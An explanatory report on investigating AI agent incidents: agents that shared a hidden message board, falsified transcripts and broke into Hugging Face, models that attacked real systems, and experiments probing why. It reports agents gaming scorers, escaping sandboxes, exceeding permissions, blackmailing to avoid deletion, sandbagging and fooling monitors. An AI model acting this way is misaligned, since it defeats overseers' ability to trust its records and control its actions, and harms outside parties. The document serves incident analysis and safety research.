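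The researchers say that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Semafor, which treats the inquiry as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, is therefore too harsh in saying that the idea "came up short". The numbers of agents and messages are also easier to check than the accounts of what individual agents intended, which depend more on a model's summary.

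### What the falsified transcripts mean

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the permitted way, so some looked for ways to change what the transcripts recorded. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or its result did not match what had happened.

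All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests of the technique. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. None of these tests affects the main findings. But 7% is a minimum, because the researchers used an AI model to search for falsified entries and know that it missed some. If it found only half of the affected transcripts, the true share would be about 15%. The search was also better at finding clumsy changes than careful ones. The researchers argue that if agents had managed large, invisible changes, some intermediate attempts would probably have turned up. This is reasonable, but a large change could still have gone undetected.

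A falsified transcript is still partly useful, because the agent had to prepare the deception first and those preparations remained visible. An investigator can trust the record up to that point and look for a second source for what comes after it. The agents discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning, and the researchers saw no sign that the agents wanted to alter that reasoning.

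The best second source is a record that the agent could not reach. If a transcript showed an agent listing its own files at 14:05, but Hugging Face's logs showed a request from the same agent at that moment, the mismatch would expose the false entry. Such comparisons were harder here because the transcripts did not give the time of each action. The researchers had to estimate the times, and they could check their method against exact times from OpenAI for only 20 actions.

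Agents may also have been able to alter the message board's record, because they had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it a day before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the record in any important way. With Du and Chen's sealed records, they could have checked whether it had been changed.

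OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the outside researchers say that agents altered the transcripts they received from OpenAI. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a separate log, but neither report shows that they do. This matters because a monitor that relies on a false record may miss the next incident.

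### The causes

The two reports name four main causes between them. Each has some evidence behind it, but nobody has published the test that would confirm it:

| Cause | Evidence | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had solved | Repeat the runs without those tasks |
| A shared service not designed to keep users apart | Agents combined their discoveries through it | Give each agent a separate copy |
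| Gaps in monitoring | Staff missed or underrated signs for two months | Show the old alerts to people who don't know the outcome |
| Training that rewarded cheating | Cheating became more common during training | Retrain the model without those rewards |

The evidence about impossible tasks is the most striking. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

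(93 ÷ 22) ÷ (7 ÷ 78) ≈ 47

Some unsolved tasks may just be very hard. But ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks that went unsolved. Both figures could be correct if models solved some of the impossible tasks by a forbidden route, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer.

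The agents did not know that the scorer made no such check. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past a check they had read about in the benchmark's paper, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the check worked. Their mistaken belief passes the counterfactual test, because the attack would probably not have happened without it. Correcting that belief would still be a poor repair, because telling agents that nobody checks their methods would have prevented this break-in by making it easier to cheat.

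OpenAI gives a simpler explanation and says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Which explanation is right affects what to fix, because hiding the solutions would not stop agents that already have them and are trying to learn how the scorer works.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At the time, the company used such monitoring mainly for its internal coding agents and less for research runs. The claim is plausible, since agents wrote openly about finding a secret message board. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, whereas on 27 June people had the relevant facts and let the run continue. In October, METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that found several new weaknesses.

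The evidence on training comes from OpenAI's review of its old records. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent needed to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for it, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI says such cases also earned rewards. Agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run progressed. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

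These trends are consistent with the model having learned to cheat from its rewards, although other things also change during training. The causes are also connected, because the research model had trained while the message board existed. Rebuilding the service in July removed the old messages but not what the model had learned from having access to them. Correcting the input afterwards was not enough, as with the invented bank whose model had retrained on faulty data.

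### Security or training

Some critics see the incident mainly as a security failure. In a letter to OpenAI, US congressman Greg Casar blamed improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices by OpenAI and its software supplier. Dubach finds explanations that look only at the model weak, because a model acts through tools, accounts and networks that people have set up. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

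The argument for tighter security is strong in this incident, because agents that were unable to leave notes for one another or reach the internet could not have carried out the attack, whatever they had learned in training. Isolation, like a limit on Knight's positions, also works when nobody has yet found the cause of the failure.

The case for training rests on how the agents behaved when the security failed. After OpenAI closed the known routes on 6 July, the agents found others in about two days. An agent that keeps looking for a way out tests every barrier far more than one that reports that its task is impossible. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that it uses in its products, the rate at which they attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. This shows that behaviour can change a great deal while the barriers stay the same.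 But the result doesn't measure the effect of training, because OpenAI changed the instructions and software instead.

Readers can't calculate how likely each model's agents were to join the attack, because OpenAI withheld some details of how many it launched. The research model ran 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol ran 5%, but if OpenAI had launched 19 research agents for every Sol agent, agents from the two models would have been equally likely to join.

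According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley instead criticised the people in charge, calling OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. The decision of 27 June is the best evidence for his criticism. But stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs that began on 7 July.

Stronger isolation is probably the better first repair for the next benchmark run, because OpenAI can install it quickly and test it. It will help less with agents that need internet access to do their jobs, and training and monitoring matter more for those agents.

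### The independence of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 to do the analysis.

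In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the inquiry and provided data on only one week. Axios called the inquiry incomplete and limited in scope. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Allspaw had found the same gap in electronic trading after Knight's losses.

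METR's reply is in the report itself. Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also praise OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming.

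This answer is unusually frank and concedes part of the criticism. It gives readers good reason to trust the report's account of the agents' behaviour, much of which embarrasses OpenAI. It gives them less reason to trust the report's tone, and no reason to assume that the excluded topics were free of problems.

A discovery at about the same time shows how much the scope mattered. Reuters reported that in late August researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board for roughly two months. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and did not belong in a report on it.

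Defining one incident this way is defensible, but it makes the cause harder to find. OpenAI's report attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Two similar message boards make it look less rare, as do OpenAI researchers' comments to the METR team that these models had tended to create such boards since at least May. The outside researchers were not allowed to answer some questions, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

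### Anthropic's evaluation runs

Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs in July 2026. According to METR's account in The Decoder, Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes agents from both companies hacking outside systems during security tests.

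OpenAI ran both the models and the environment they escaped from, so it could compare transcripts with its own network records. Anthropic's review, by contrast, involved an environment that an outside evaluator had misconfigured. When an evaluator runs the environment, an investigator may need the evaluator's settings and logs as well as the developer's transcripts. It is also easy for the developer to stop investigating once it finds the evaluator's mistake. Correcting the settings may well prevent the same escape, but it does not explain why the agents used the opening.

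There has also been less outside scrutiny. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a March test of its monitoring, but no report on an inquiry into these incidents. METR may have done work that it has not published, but outsiders have no METR account to compare with Anthropic's.

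## Model forensics: testing why an agent acted as it did

When an AI agent breaks a rule, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have understood and gone ahead anyway. Model forensics tries to find out which by experiment. This question did not arise for Knight's router, which followed its code. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that argues for the field, calls a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent.

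The right repair depends on why the agent acted. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a command the filter doesn't recognise, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* predicts that developers will under-react for as long as the motive is unclear.

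### The blocked commit

*Model Incrimination* (2026), the research paper behind the post, studies six situations in which AI agents misbehave. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for possible explanations, then change the situation to test them.

In one case, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library. Type errors are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. Kimi then had to add a small marker file and commit it, which means saving it to the project's history. The library already contained a great many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the errors would take to fix,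 and sometimes included claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers worked out what each explanation predicted:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses the workaround less | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thought it was not supposed to fix the errors | Asked about the case as an outsider, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
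| Kimi knew that the user would disapprove | It tries to hide the workaround | No sign of this |

In the third test, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A narrow review would miss the workaround. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors, but it did not. The researchers concluded that Kimi tends to avoid effort, and found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

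The first half of that conclusion is fairly well supported. A model that found the task too difficult would produce a similar pattern, because fewer errors also make a task easier, but Kimi's own remarks were about the amount of work.

The second half is much weaker, as the post acknowledges. Kimi may have recognised the test, or the choice of reviews may have confused it. It may also have been willing to cut corners but not to hide doing so. This last possibility matters most, because the post's definition of misalignment requires only that the model acted knowingly, and a person can knowingly break a rule without hiding it. The outsider test counts slightly against Kimi, because Kimi could evidently tell what the right course was.

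The number of runs matters here too. Suppose a model hides one workaround in ten and asks for a narrow review only when it does so. A hundred runs would contain about 13 workarounds, and the chance that none of them is hidden is 0.9¹³ ≈ 25%. The researchers would need about 29 workarounds, or some 220 runs, to bring that chance below 5%. They could also give the same choice to a model with secret orders to hide its shortcuts. If that model didn't choose the narrow review either, the test could not have detected Kimi hiding a workaround.

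### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

The post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it, apparently to preserve itself. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction was a large contributing cause, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

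In another case, Kimi had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics. It often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They attribute the copying to poor judgement. But having to write the note may also have suggested to Kimi that somebody was checking, so the result is also consistent with a model that cheats only when it thinks it is unobserved.

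*Why did my model do that?* reports that DeepSeek R1 deceived people partly to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and placed in its history. None of the other models they studied did this.

These cases are good evidence that investigators should not infer a motive from an action. They are weak evidence of how often the innocent explanation is right, because the post chose them to make that point. A researcher replying to *Why did my model do that?* complains that "the model is confused" has become an extremely common objection. The researcher's team had studied whether OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on tests, running many variations to rule out confusion. They concluded that o3 did so at least partly to avoid consequences for its deployment or to keep its abilities.

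### An innocent explanation withdrawn

Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security exercises because an outside evaluator had left the internet connected. In July 2026, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

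Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on the transcripts. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

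They then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. The model stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

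Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The same kind of test gave a different result:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 kept accessing the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

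Opus 4.7 already described the company as real. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. Its action was closer to a careless mistake, and clearly stating what it was allowed to attack would probably have prevented it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a separate incident at their organisation, the UK AI Security Institute. During a test there in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary in up to 16 places to say or suggest that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

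With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns. Yet when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes the model's current approach is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the owner must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all in favour of continuing.

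Motivated reasoning fits neither definition well. The model's stated belief was false, as in a mistake, but the correct information did not stop it. Knowing which information changes the behaviour, and for how long, is more useful for choosing a repair than classifying the behaviour. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A single warning at the start of a long task is therefore a weak safeguard.

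### Whether "motive" is the right word

The most basic objection to model forensics is that one action can fit many motives, including some that no person would have. Asking the model doesn't establish which motive it acted on. *Why did my model do that?* describes a model that sometimes reported a company's wrongdoing and gave several reasons at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed the model's behaviour most, although ethics was not the reason it gave most often.

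Features of the situation can also act in combination, like the two faults in the loan example. In a separate study, UK AISI varies 12 features independently and uses statistics to estimate how each affects the rate of forbidden actions. It classes six of the features as strategic and six as non-strategic.

A deeper objection is that a model may not have motives in the human sense. The warning-shot post, drawing on comments by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, suggests that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. Mythos 5's answers give some support to this. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% when told that its answer was a private note. If the model's answer depends on who will read it, there may be no single answer to whether it knew its actions might do harm.

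Researchers have looked for evidence inside the model, using a tool that translates its internal activity into text. At 19% of the points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's text described something real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

The post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Kimi's "laziness" then means that it takes more shortcuts as the work increases, whatever happens inside it. This definition is enough for choosing many repairs, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do in situations unlike those the investigators have tried.

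Newer models are also harder to test, because many of them recognise the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may behave better when they suspect a test.

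### What a rerun requires

All these experiments depend on somebody having kept the right records. The post sets out the minimum:

- the full history of messages between the user, the agent and its tools
- snapshots of the files the agent was working on
- an environment close enough to the original to rerun
- reasoning that people can read

The third is the hardest, because an investigator can't restore a live website to its state during the original run. Researchers usually have another AI model imitate the missing services, which gives the agent another reason to suspect a test. Even small changes can alter the rest of a run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web-browsing agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. When the researchers removed the valid option an agent had chosen, this error appeared in only 38% of cases, and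 the run diverged from the original within one step.

Readable reasoning can suggest explanations that investigators would not have thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented search results in place of defamatory stories about Anthropic, which looked like deception. A closer look showed that the model had taken the stories for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. An automatic monitor that answers yes-or-no questions about a transcript would not have suggested this explanation. Readable reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that the target was simulated.

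Investigators also have to find the right transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few organisations could run a search on that scale, so the post calls for monitors with few false alarms.

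### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the whole incident, as Leveson does, and treat the agent's reasoning as one link in a chain of causes. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and surrounding code. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

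Applied to the Opus 4.7 incident, the framework gives something like this:

| Group | Possible cause | Record that would help test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training that rewarded persistence more than checking permission | Training records, and access to the model | Change the training |
| Contextual factor | An open internet connection, and no list of permitted targets | The prompt and the network settings | Isolate the test and state its limits |
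| Cognitive error | Treating a similar name as permission | The transcript, with its reasoning | Require proof of permission before an attack |

Anthropic's reruns support the contextual factor and the cognitive error. The system factor is only a hypothesis. Investigators can use the framework to generate such hypotheses, but they still need the experiments to test them. The groups also overlap. If an evaluator leaves the limits out of every prompt, the omission is a problem with the system as well as with any one task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever group helps investigators find a useful repair.

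Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include a short set of records, and that companies keep a fuller set to give investigators on request. The records cover the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident databases rely mostly on voluntary reports and rarely include sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. Keeping that material may conflict with users' privacy, a problem that Ezell and colleagues leave largely to future work.

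To share such records, the UK institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

Agents may also interfere with the records, as some of OpenAI's did. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most important security systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing a misbehaving model at Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately.

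### Tracing behaviour back to training

METR's proposal for investigations, published on 28 July 2026, covers an agent's training as well as the run in which it misbehaved. The proposal followed a review in which METR counted 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address its cause.

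Two inquiries since then differ in how much of this they allow:

| What METR asks for | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, after its four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the models involved | Outsiders could not rerun the main model | Anthropic reran the models itself |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | METR may read transcripts from other periods too |
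| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | Anthropic searched its own training records |
| Remove training data and measure the effect | Outside the agreed scope | Anthropic tested adding training tasks |
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |

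Wijk and colleagues therefore had much less access for the OpenAI inquiry than METR had asked for a month earlier. Anthropic has promised considerably better terms, but the promised access has not yet produced any findings.

Researchers can apply the "but for" test to training by removing the tasks they suspect of causing a behavior and training the model again. This takes far more resources than rerunning a transcript. Like other "but for" tests, it can miss a cause when a second one is enough to produce the behavior by itself. METR reserves such tests for the most thorough investigations, which it accepts could take weeks or months.

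So far the evidence on training is inconclusive. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to Anthropic's training records. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in those records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the tasks involved directly rewarded such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment tasks to the training reduced the bias, but this does not show that a lack of such tasks caused it.
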